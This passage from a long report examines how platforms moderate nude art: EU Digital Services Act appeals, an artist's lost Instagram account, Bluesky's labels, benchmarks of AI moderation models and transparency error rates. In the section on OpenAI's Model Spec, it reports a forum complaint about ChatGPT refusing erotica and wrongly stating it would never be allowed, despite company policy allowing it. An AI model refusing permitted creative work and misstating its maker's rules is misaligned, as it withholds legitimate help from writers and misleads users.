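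Other groups have made the same objection. The German civil rights organisation GFF complained to Ireland's regulator under Article 17 on behalf of an Instagram user in Dublin. In May 2026, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) joined *BUTT Magazine*, Queer Gallery and other organisations in demanding that Meta say which rules their blocked accounts had broken and whether a person or a machine had decided to block them. They also wanted a person to confirm that content was forbidden before Meta blocked an account.

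**Article 20** gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle complaints diligently and give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. Meta took a day to reject Shapiro's appeal, which doesn't prove that software decided it, since a person can review an account in a few minutes. Either way, Meta decided without an explanation from Shapiro.

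Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

Shapiro (2025) recommended these bodies to artists in *Here's how the EU is aiding artists in tackling social media moderation*, nine months before she lost her account. She interviewed Raphael Kneer, the managing director of one body, User Rights, who hoped that some would eventually specialise in subjects such as artistic freedom. But the Paris painter Armando Cabba told her he might not have the time or the will to go through another third party. Shapiro later took her own case to User Rights.

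### Two procedures and a change to appeals

User Rights confirmed on 25 June 2026 that it had asked Meta for the information it needed. By then the account had been gone for more than six months. The other procedure is a complaint to the CNMC, Spain's competition authority, which is also the country's coordinator for the DSA. When Dawson reported on the case on 30 July, the CNMC had not yet made an initial assessment or set a timetable. As of December 2026, no decision in either procedure appears to be public.

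A ruling by User Rights could come sooner, but Meta could ignore it. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, but the Board hears only a few cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body like User Rights, received more than 500 disputes over posts that platforms had removed for adult nudity or sexual activity. It decided more than 200 of them and overturned the platform's decision in 48% of those, according to The Capitol Forum.

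That figure is high, but people are more likely to pursue a dispute they expect to win, so it is weak evidence about removals in general. Very few people get this far. Instagram reported removing nudity about 2.8 million times in the EU in the second half of 2025. In the same period, it closed 3,306 accounts for nudity and 90,414 for "adult sexual material". Shapiro's account may not be counted in either figure, because Meta gave a different reason for closing it.

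The complaint to the CNMC could have wider effects, since regulators can fine companies and order them to change their procedures. But national coordinators mainly supervise companies based in their own countries, and Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the CNMC may have to pass the case to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The process could be slow. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) reports that a complaint about Meta's recommendation feeds waited more than a year before the Irish regulator opened an investigation.

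Andra Matei, who runs Avant-Garde Lawyers, considers the case novel because it concerns a whole account. She wants everything Shapiro lost to count in law: her archive, her audience, her professional visibility and a place for public debate. The DSA already requires reasons and an appeal when a platform closes an account, so the case is new mainly in its argument about proportionality.

In 1990, the Contemporary Arts Center in Cincinnati faced obscenity charges over seven photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and won, after arguing that the court should consider his whole career. The Center for Art Law suggests that platforms could similarly look at an artist's entire account before censoring single images. This might have helped Shapiro, because seven years of posts would have made it obvious that the stickers were an art project, but it could also have hurt her by showing Meta how often she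 displayed what its rule forbids.

The European Commission and national regulators enforce the DSA against the largest platforms. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, about six weeks before Shapiro's appeal, it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025).

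Meta then offered to change its system. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made the offer legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that people contesting a decision will get a text field and can attach up to three files. The Commission told her that closing this part of its investigation didn't mean it had found Meta compliant.

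An artist could attach an exhibition catalogue or a photograph of the painting on its easel, evidence that Instagram's reviewers have rarely had until now. But when Meta tried a similar text field in 2018, very little of what people wrote supported their case, perhaps partly because people can't usefully answer an accusation they don't understand. Shapiro could have explained her project, but she couldn't have rebutted a charge of spamming or impersonation that nobody had made. The new text field will therefore work best if Meta also improves its notices.

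Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will read the evidence and how much of the work software will do. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for reversing wrongful suspensions. Her group recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, more than 360 of them in EU countries.

### The French suit over Courbet's painting

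Before the DSA, the French schoolteacher Frédéric Durand-Baïssas spent eight years in a dispute with Facebook over a similar loss. In 2011, he posted a photograph of Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866), a realistic painting of a woman's vulva and abdomen that hangs in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. Facebook closed his account, and he sought €20,000 in damages.

The courts spent the first few years deciding where he could sue. Facebook's terms required disputes to be heard in California courts, but a Paris court ruled in 2015 that this clause was unfair to consumers, and an appeal court agreed in 2016. The rulings mattered well beyond art, because few people would travel to California to sue over a Facebook account.

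In March 2018, a Paris court ruled that Facebook had been at fault for closing the account without notice or an explanation. It awarded no damages, because the teacher hadn't proved harm. It also didn't decide whether Facebook had wrongly censored the painting. Waite writes that the court ruled Facebook had made "the wrong call". That is true of how Facebook closed the account, but it goes too far if it means Facebook had to allow the Courbet. The two sides settled in 2019, with Facebook agreeing to donate to a French art association, so no higher court took up the question.

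During the dispute, Facebook changed its rule to allow photographs of nude paintings, though no judge had ordered it to. Waite dates the change to 2015, while the Center for Art Law dates it to 2018 and attributes it to the Courbet affair.

Shapiro is in a better position than the teacher was. She can complain in Spain, and Article 17 now spells out a duty to explain, which he had to establish in court. But regulators don't usually award damages. If she later sued for compensation, she would probably face the difficulty that defeated his claim, and would need evidence of what the account had been worth to her, such as sales records or lost commissions.

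## Models that read the rule, and labels that users choose

When Meta removes a nude, nobody on its networks can see it. Bluesky, which has nearly 40 million users, usually leaves nudes up and labels them, and each user chooses what to do with pictures with each label.

### Bluesky's four labels for sex and nudity

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* lists the four labels with their default settings and measures how often and how quickly Bluesky applied the labels in 2025. The counts cover posts that the researchers could still retrieve.

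| Label | What Bluesky means by it | Default | Posts labelled | Median time after posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| porn | Explicit sexual images | Hide | 7.4 million | 5.5 seconds |
| sexual | Sexual images without nudity | Warn | 2.2 million | 6.2 seconds |
| nudity | Non-sexual nudity, such as artistic nudes | Show | 271,000 | 8.1 seconds |
| sexual-figurative | Art with explicit or suggestive sexual themes | Show | 135,000 | 10.8 days |

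The first three labels come mostly from Bluesky's software, which acts on scores from the company Hive. The fourth is slow because people apply it. According to Bluesky's own report on 2024, staff mostly used it when artists appealed because the software had misclassified their drawings. An illustrator who posts an erotic drawing may therefore see it labelled "porn" within seconds, which hides it from everyone who has kept the default settings. The label stays unless the illustrator appeals. A successful appeal changes the label and makes the drawing visible again, but by then most of the people who would have come across it have probably moved on.

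The software checks for "porn" first, then "sexual", then "nudity". In the code that Bluesky published in April 2024, it labels an image "porn" if the image scores high enough in Hive's category for photo-realistic nudity or sex acts. A nude photograph, or a painting by a hyper-realist like Kit King, could therefore get that label before the software checks for "nudity". This evidently doesn't happen every time, since the audit found fine-art nude photographs under "nudity". Bluesky may also have changed the code.

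Bluesky also adopted some of Hive's definitions. Hive counts exposed breasts as female nudity but only genitals as male nudity, the same distinction that Meta and Tumblr made. But Bluesky itself chose which of Hive's 128 scores to use. Its software uses 16 and ignores those for cleavage, swimwear and shirtless men, so a picture can score 1.00 for cleavage without getting a label.

### What users can change

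Users can hide posts with a particular label, put a warning over them or show them normally. But according to the documentation of the AT Protocol, the technical system Bluesky runs on, only adults who have switched on adult content can click through the warning on posts labelled "porn" or "sexual". The "nudity" label has no age limit.

Artists can apply "porn", "sexual" and "nudity" to their own posts. The documentation doesn't list "sexual-figurative" among the labels they can choose, so an artist who wants to warn viewers about an erotic drawing has to pick a label that describes it less well.

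People who dislike Bluesky's labels can add other labelling services. A museum, for example, could run one that marks nude paintings as art. But Bluesky builds its own service into its app, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to use a different app on the same network, which most people probably won't do. Users also can't switch off takedowns, or the labels that Bluesky applies to comply with the law in countries such as Germany and Turkey.

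Users can choose what to do with a category, but not what Bluesky puts in it. Someone who likes Schiele but doesn't want to see pornographic photographs has no suitable setting if both are labelled "porn". Bluesky also picks the defaults, which matter a lot to artists who want strangers to find their work, because many of those strangers have never opened the settings.

The audit's high accuracy figures can't reveal this kind of mistake, because they show only whether a post deserved some label, not whether Bluesky had chosen the right one. The researchers reviewed 111 posts with each label and agreed that all 111 marked "porn" and 104 of those marked "nudity" needed a label. A life drawing marked "porn" instead of "nudity" would still have counted as correct, although Bluesky hides posts marked "porn" by default and shows those marked "nudity".

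Bluesky reversed about 207,000 labels on posts, most of them from the automated categories. That is under 2% of the labels in the audit, but the figure excludes mistakes that nobody contested.

### Giving the policy to a model

Majumdar and colleagues built a test called ModerationBench, published in September 2026, to find out whether vision-language models could apply Bluesky's policy better than its existing system. It contains 4,000 posts in four equal groups:

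- random posts
- posts that Bluesky had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts by verified organisations such as newspapers and universities

Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. They weren't professional moderators, and they judged replies without seeing the conversation. They also wrote extra rules for difficult subjects, including artistic nudity, so the labels treated as correct partly reflect their own views about art.

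The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. On the random posts, Bluesky's system scored 0.22 because of its low recall, while the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60. The results fit a sample with about 24 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky caught 3 and Gemini caught 16 but also raised 13 false alarms. The gap is large, but the exact figures deserve little weight because one more catch would have raised Bluesky's score to 0.29.

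A higher score is not necessarily good for artists. "Unsafe" here means that a post deserves any of Bluesky's labels, including "nudity", so a model can improve its score by finding more nude paintings.

The researchers varied how much of the policy they gave the models. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. For the labels that software applies, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude turn documentation from the vendor, Hive, into policy points, which made up much of the detailed text given to the models.

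That text is also unclear about art. The definition of "porn" includes full-frontal nudity, while "nudity" covers non-sexual pictures of naked bodies, including artistic ones. Michelangelo's *David* fits both, but the models had to assign a single label. The details under "porn" also include "non-artistic drawings" of breasts or genitals, such as doodles and graffiti. The policy has no test for what is artistic, so a quick charcoal sketch could count as pornography if a model classifies it as non-artistic.

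The researchers also tried showing the models Bluesky's past decisions instead of the longer policy. Gemini did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but at nearly three times the cost. For artists, this approach would bring back the problem of models inheriting mistakes from past decisions.

### Drawings that two models label differently

Majumdar and colleagues compared two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Both had the full policy and usually chose the same label. When they disagreed about adult content, Gemma often chose "sexual" or "sexual-figurative" where Qwen chose "porn".

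Two researchers then judged which model had been right. They preferred Gemma's label in 89% of the cases where it was "sexual" and Qwen's was "porn", but in only 62% of those where Gemma's label was "sexual-figurative". People, too, seem to find it harder to say when a drawing is pornographic. Across all types of disagreement between the models, the researchers' agreement score with each other was only 0.27.

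With Bluesky's default settings, Gemma's label would leave such a drawing visible and Qwen's would hide it. Bluesky could therefore hide or reveal many erotic drawings by switching models without changing its policy, and an artist who reread the policy would not find out why.

Artistic nudes carry a similar risk, since the choice between "nudity" and "porn" also depends on whether a model classifies a picture as sexual. ModerationBench has no separate group of artworks, so it can't measure how often models would mislabel artistic nudes.

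Some models barely respond to a new policy. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect hazards on a fixed list. The model scored 0.14 on the random posts using that list and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it is based on scored 0.44. Training had apparently fixed some of Llama Guard's standards too firmly for a new policy to replace them.

### One nude painting under three policies

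In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their decisions when the policy changes. They wrote policies for different settings, such as a family service, a lingerie shop and a museum's digital archive. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nipples and whether it was a work of art, and the majority answer counted. A fixed formula for each policy then turned those facts into "block" or "pass".

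Suppose the picture is an oil painting of a naked woman lying on a sofa, with her nipples visible. The models record that it is art and shows exposed nipples, and find nothing else of note.

The museum archive's policy blocks exposed nipples or genitals unless the picture is art or shows nudity from a cultural custom or sport, so the painting passes. It also passes under the policy for a creative community, which has exceptions for art and medicine. The family policy bans exposed nipples even in art, so it blocks the painting.

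The results can change if the models record the facts differently:

| Policy | Recorded as art | Not recorded as art | Recorded as art, with a suggestive pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum archive | Pass | Block | Block |
| Creative community | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Family service | Block | Block | Block |

The museum's policy is surprisingly prudish. It has no art exception for suggestive poses, deep kissing or swimwear, so it allows a painted nude but not a painting of a woman in a bikini. It lists "spreading legs" as an example of a suggestive act, which would probably exclude Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* and many of Schiele's drawings. Its stated principle is "Classical Art, Not Modern Erotica". Many curators would object, and they could point to the exact clause they want changed.

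They would find it harder to argue about how the models decide what is art. The instructions describe a "recognized work of art", with oil paintings, sculpture and "high-art photography" as examples. An unknown artist's oil painting fits one of these examples but isn't widely recognised. A nude drawn on a tablet isn't among the examples.

Even the policies' wording can conflict with the formulas. The policy for a dating app allows artistic content and blocks exposed nipples. Someone reading it couldn't tell which rule applies to a nude painting, but the formula blocks it.

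The test has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears with several policies. Nearly all the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Song and colleagues paired cases with the same image but different right answers, and gave credit only if a model got both right. A model that blocked everything would fail every pair, even though it would have a respectable-sounding F1 of 67% on the test.

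| Model | F1 | Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger version) | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |

The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on similar pairs and rewarded it for scoring the image as less acceptable under the policy that blocked it. Without that comparison in training, its F1 fell to 59.2%. A model can evidently learn to follow a policy more closely, but someone has to train it to do so.

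The scores cover seven kinds of risk, from nudity to brand logos, but don't measure how well the models handle art. The museum policy appeared only in training, so there is no result for it either.

### When the picture isn't enough

Moderators sometimes need to know who posted a picture and why. Lu and colleagues designed RuleSafe-VL, published in May 2026, to test whether models notice when such information is missing. They split public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. They also assembled 2,166 cases, each with an image and text.

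In 360 of the 666 cases about nudity, the correct answer was that there was not enough information to decide, because the audience or purpose was unknown and could change the outcome. Gemini 3.1 recognised only 4% of these cases, GPT-5.4 14% and Claude Opus 4.6 33%, and they decided the rest without enough evidence. A smaller model, InternVL3.5-8B, recognised 94%, but it also declined to decide more than half of the cases that had enough information.

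The researchers then added the missing audience and purpose, and varied them for the same picture. A model got credit for a picture only if it judged every version correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B did best on nudity, with 53%. Two human experts averaged 84% on a sample from all three of the test's subjects, so the models' errors don't seem to come from impossible questions.

Meta's art exception is an override, a kind of rule that models had trouble with. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for safety work, had the highest score for recognising which content rules applied, with an F1 of 84%, but it scored zero for identifying overrides. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on overrides, with 73%. A platform that chose a model for its ability to detect nudity could end up with one that applies exceptions poorly.

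RuleSafe-VL doesn't test the art exception. The researchers collected nearly 2,000 nudes from WikiArt as possible test images, but the only purposes they supplied were medical, educational or public safety, and in some cases they supplied none. They never told the models that a picture was on show in a gallery, which is what many artists would most like a moderator to know. Companies have released stronger models since this test and the one by Song and colleagues, and those may do better.

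### Rules for what AI systems may create

AI developers write similar rules for the pictures and stories their own systems produce. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

OpenAI was considering looser rules on sexual content in 2024. Asked about pornography, an employee who had helped write the spec said the answer "depends on your definition of porn", and that sexuality or nudity was important in some users' creative work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. A company spokesperson said OpenAI didn't intend its models to generate pornography, which could be consistent with the employee's remarks, depending on the definition.

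In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a revision meant to let people create "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping safeguards against real harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, outlined its three levels. The spec prohibited only sexual content involving minors outright. It restricted some other material, such as dangerous information and sensitive personal data. It classed erotica and gore as "sensitive", so the model could produce them in appropriate contexts. The model could also transform erotic material a user supplied, for example by translating a poem.

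Whether a novelist can get help with a love scene depends largely on the phrase "appropriate contexts". The scene presumably qualifies as part of a literary novel but may not if requested on its own. The model has to infer which case applies from a few lines of conversation, and the novelist can't see what would lead it to allow the scene.

The published rule also didn't match what people could do with the product. Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the revision clearly departed from OpenAI's earlier ban on all sexual content, but that the company moved to loosen ChatGPT's own limits only eight months later. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user complained about a ChatGPT response stating that explicit content would never be allowed, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just promised erotica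 for adults. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, but the user also asked what counts as erotica under ChatGPT's definition, which is a fair question for a company that uses the word in its rules.

A refusal usually harms a writer less than a deletion harms a painter, because the writer can rephrase the request or write the scene without help. But a refusal leaves no finished work that anyone could defend on appeal.

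### Who decides what "artistic" means

A written policy makes some values visible. Anyone can see that the museum policy bans swimwear and that Hive's definitions treat women's chests differently from men's. The labels behind Yahoo's classifier are unreleased, so the public can't inspect them in the same way. When a platform adopts a model that applies its written policy, critics have specific rules to criticise.

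However, they can criticise only the written part. Gemma and Qwen had the same instructions but disagreed about which drawings were pornographic, so the difference must have come from how Google and Alibaba trained them. A platform that publishes its policy without saying which model applies it has left out part of the standard. This may not matter much for most photographs, but it matters a lot for erotic drawings and nude paintings, where the decision often depends on a single word such as "artistic" or "sexual".

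Longer definitions would help a little. For instance, a policy could specify that tablet drawings count as art, which would settle a class of cases. But a very precise definition would exclude work its writers hadn't imagined.

Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to quote the parts of the policy behind each decision. When Gemma and Qwen agreed on a label, they tended to quote the same rules, with a correlation of 0.82. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. In disputes over adult content, Qwen more often quoted the rule on "porn", while Gemma more often quoted rules on milder or drawn material. Each model never quoted about half of the policy's 177 rules. With such quotations, an artist would at least know which clause to contest. But they may not show the real cause of a decision, since the models produced them afterwards and could have found a rule to fit a label they had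 already chosen.

The method Song and colleagues used to build their test may be more useful to artists. It records separately whether a picture is art before applying any rule, so a platform that used it could show the artist that entry. If the software had entered "no", the artist could send an exhibition catalogue as evidence. An artist told only that a painting is "porn" has to guess whether the software failed to classify it as art, flagged the pose or applied a rule with no exception for art.

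## What published criteria and error rates can show

A better explanation would help an artist contest one decision, but outsiders need figures on many decisions to show that a platform regularly mistakes nude paintings for pornography. The DSA requires large platforms to publish some of these figures.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms that moderate with software to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms report twice a year and, under Article 42, must break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. They now have to use common templates. According to the European Commission, the first reports in this format, covering the second half of 2025, were due by the end of February 2026.

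*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, explains that the template names three measures for posts that software removed: accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were right, but neither the law nor the template specifies which data platforms should use to calculate it. A company can pay people to re-check a random sample of its decisions. It can also report the share of decisions that no appeal reversed, which costs almost nothing and rises whenever the company grants fewer appeals.

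A breakdown by language is much more useful for insults and threats than for a charcoal nude. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) classes nudity as "language agnostic". The law doesn't require a breakdown by kind of picture, so a platform can comply fully without revealing how often its software flags art.

Article 24 adds a public database, to which platforms must submit their reasons "without undue delay" when they restrict a post or an account. Eight large social networks submitted 630 million entries in the second half of 2025, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Each entry records facts such as the grounds for the decision and whether software made it. The post itself is left out, so researchers can study how a platform describes its decisions but can't check whether a removed picture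 was a pornographic photograph or a work by Schiele.

The descriptions in the database are often vague too. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) found that platforms used broad categories and mostly cited their terms of service without naming the exact provision. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) found that platforms made little use of the optional fields that would give context. Shahi and colleagues (2025) found that such problems persisted a year after the database opened.

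The common templates haven't solved this. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 30 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but submitted only 170,000 such entries to the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their entries as fully automated. The two sources therefore give different impressions of whether people or software removed nudes from Instagram. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat had put 91% of its decisions in an unclear "other" category, Facebook 70% and Instagram 49%.

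In *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn compared Instagram's reports with its database entries and its earlier reports. They treated mismatches as a reason for further questions, not as a measure of wrong decisions. That seems right, because two counts can differ even if no picture was wrongly removed.

### What Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat report about nudity

Instagram's report on the first half of 2025 predates the templates, but it gives separate EU figures for nudity and sexual activity:

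| | Removed posts | Posts with reduced reach |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,702,347 | 1,849,505 |
| Share handled by software | 92% | 100% |
| Complaints | 364,143 | 489 |
| Decisions reversed after a complaint | 215,448 | 258 |

Nudity accounted for 12% of the posts that Instagram removed but 39% of those it restored after a complaint. About 59% of complaints about nudity removals succeeded, compared with 16% for hateful conduct. Instagram's software may make more mistakes about nudity, or reviewers may find those mistakes easier to recognise.

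Meta's indicator of accuracy was the "automation overturn rate", the percentage of the items software acted on that Meta later restored. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Instagram posts, the rate ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish, but Meta gave no rate for nudity. Meta acknowledged that some restored posts hadn't been mistakes and that some mistakes are never corrected.

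Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also gives worldwide figures for the prevalence of nudity, an estimate of the share of content views that break the rule. On Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to using large language models to "close enforcement gaps". Snapchat publishes a similar measure, the "violative view rate", which Snap put at 0.00514% for sexual content in the second half of 2025, or about five views in every 100,000. The two companies have different rules, so the figures don't show which of them moderates better.

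Both measures count as errors only the forbidden pictures that people saw, not the permitted pictures that the platform removed. If Facebook deleted every nude painting, its prevalence figure wouldn't get worse.

Prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. On Instagram, it appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta said it had changed how it trains reviewers, which affected their labels. Meta also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, so part of Facebook's later decline could come from the new method. If the models that measure prevalence make some of the same mistakes as the models that remove posts, the prevalence figures won't show those mistakes.

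Meta publishes "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. Across all subjects, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had earlier reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second sounds far better because it is a share of all posts, including the vast number that nobody would have thought of removing.

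An artist would want to know what share of permitted nudes Meta removes. On its page about nudity, Meta lists prevalence, the number of posts it acted on, the share it found before anyone reported them, appeals and restored posts, but it gives no error rate for art.

### How 99.1% accuracy can hide a third of the art

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 images. Its rule forbids explicit images but allows nude artworks, and its classifier produces these results:

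| Type of image | Images | Share flagged | Flagged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Nude artworks | 10,000 | 35% | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Neither | 970,000 | 0.5% | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| All images | 1,000,000 | 2.7% | 27,350 | 9,350 |

The classifier labels 990,650 of the million images correctly, an accuracy of 99.1%, but it flags more than a third of the art. NudeNet flagged about the same share in the test on censored works.

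Accuracy is so high because 97% of the images are easy to classify. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. If this one flagged every nude artwork, its accuracy would drop only to 98.4%, and few readers of a transparency report would notice.

Precision is more revealing. Of the 27,350 flagged images, 19,000 are explicit, so precision is 69%. But that figure doesn't show that nude artworks, which make up 1% of the images, account for 42% of the false positives.

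The platforms' own figures have a similar pattern. Trujillo and colleagues collected these from the reports on the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The published error rates cover automated moderation of every subject, not just nudity. Facebook's software apparently missed nearly half of what it should have caught, yet its accuracy still rounds to 100%. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 forbidden posts and was right almost 99% of the time. YouTube may have counted something unusual, since it reported catching nearly 100% of forbidden ads.

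Following one platform over time is just as hard. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year, but its figure for the second half was 91.8%. A change in the calculation seems a more likely explanation than software that became much worse in six months. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's public summary of the second half gave the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct" instead of accuracy. That share was 97.6%, which matches TikTok's precision in the table.

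Error rates also depend on the choice of test images. In the test by Majumdar and colleagues, the precision of Bluesky's own system fell from 100% on random posts to 83% on posts that Bluesky had labelled, drawn equally from nine labels. None of the systems they tested flagged any of 1,000 posts by newspapers, universities and similar organisations. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of zero on such a test, but that would tell readers little about how often its system wrongly flags life drawings.

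### Why successful appeals don't measure errors

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had contested internally. Most decisions are never contested, so this figure can't be used as the error rate for all moderation. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* made this mistake with an earlier figure. It reported that 35% of users' challenges to TikTok and Meta had succeeded, and concluded that more than a third of the companies' moderation decisions were unjustified.

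Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 pictures, and the first makes 100 mistakes while the second makes 600. On each platform, 200 people appeal, and only the 100 whose pictures were removed by mistake win. Both platforms have an appeal success rate of 50%, although 10% of removals were mistakes on the first and 60% on the second.

Reversals can still set a minimum for the number of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform concedes an error when it reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rule. On Instagram, the 215,448 reversals equal 12.7% of nudity removals in the first half of 2025. If all of them corrected real mistakes from that period, at least 12.7% of the removals were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because nearly four-fifths of the removals drew no complaint.

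That 12.7% isn't a strict minimum because Instagram's report also counts reversals of earlier removals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to match each reversal to the removal it corrected, and to set a target in advance. If Meta had promised that at most 5% of nudity removals would be mistaken, and the counts matched, these reversals would show that it had broken the promise as long as at least 40% of them were genuine corrections. The DSA doesn't require such a target, and Meta hasn't set one.

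Agarwal and colleagues' method could become less useful for art as appeals improve. Meta has to let people in the EU attach evidence to an appeal, and an artist might win by sending an exhibition catalogue. Agarwal and colleagues would treat that as a new decision on new evidence, not as proof that the original removal was wrong. This is fair to the reviewer, who never saw the catalogue, but the artist has still lost the post for a while because the platform decided without information it could have asked for.

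Figures from outside bodies are also selective, and they depend on whether the platform hands over the picture. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) states that the Centre overturned more than half of the nudity decisions for which it had received and reviewed the content. Euronews (2026) mentions a later successful appeal by a Czech photographer whose pictures Facebook had wrongly removed under its nudity rule.

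### Reduced reach

Instagram reduced the reach of more posts for nudity than it removed, but these reductions led to only 489 complaints, or about one for every 3,800 posts, compared with about one for every five posts removed. This is probably because a removed post is obviously gone, while a photographer whose picture reaches 200 people instead of 2,000 may think people didn't like it.

When users complained about reduced reach, Instagram lifted the restriction in 258 of 489 cases (53%), a rate not much lower than for removals. If users had contested reduced reach as often as removals, and still won 53% of the time, Instagram would have reversed about 209,000 decisions. The few who complained may have had unusually good cases, so this is a rough illustration of what the count of reversals could be missing.

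Meta's automation overturn rate counts only posts that software removed, so it leaves out posts whose reach was reduced. Including them wouldn't fully solve the problem. Meta notes that a post with reduced reach hasn't necessarily broken its Community Standards, and without a clear rule about which posts deserve less reach, nobody can say which of these decisions were errors.

This gap matters even more on Pinterest and TikTok. According to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 52% to 55% of their moderation decisions limited who could see a post.

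### An excellent score for a bad rule

Suppose the platform in the worked example replaces its classifier with one that flags every nude artwork and treats all other images as before. Whether the new classifier looks good depends on the rule:

| Platform's rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude art is allowed | 98.4% | 56% | 95% |
| Nude art is forbidden | 99.4% | 86% | 97% |

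The platform removes the same 10,000 artworks in both cases. Once it changes its rule to forbid them, the removals count as correct decisions instead of false positives, and all three figures improve.

Agarwal and colleagues define "correct" in their method as consistent with the platform's own standard. Meta's figures have the same limit. Its enforcement precision counts the removal of a nude drawn on a tablet as correct because Meta's policy forbids such drawings. Meta's removal of the Himba photographs under its published rule would also have counted as correct, at least until the Oversight Board overruled it.

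### Objections to publishing more

Pornographers could use published error rates to evade moderation. If a platform reported that its software rarely flags oil paintings, someone could run pornographic photographs through a filter that imitates brushwork, which made classifiers less likely to flag such photographs in the small *UnsafeBench* experiment. But a spammer can already find such a weakness by uploading a few dozen test images. Platforms could also publish error rates without the thresholds or test images. These rates would help an evader less than Bluesky's published thresholds do, and artists would learn more from them.

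Test images raise privacy problems as well. NudeNet's public dataset was found to contain abuse images, so platforms should not release collections of explicit photographs. They could instead let approved researchers inspect the images under supervision, and publish only the artworks whose makers agree.

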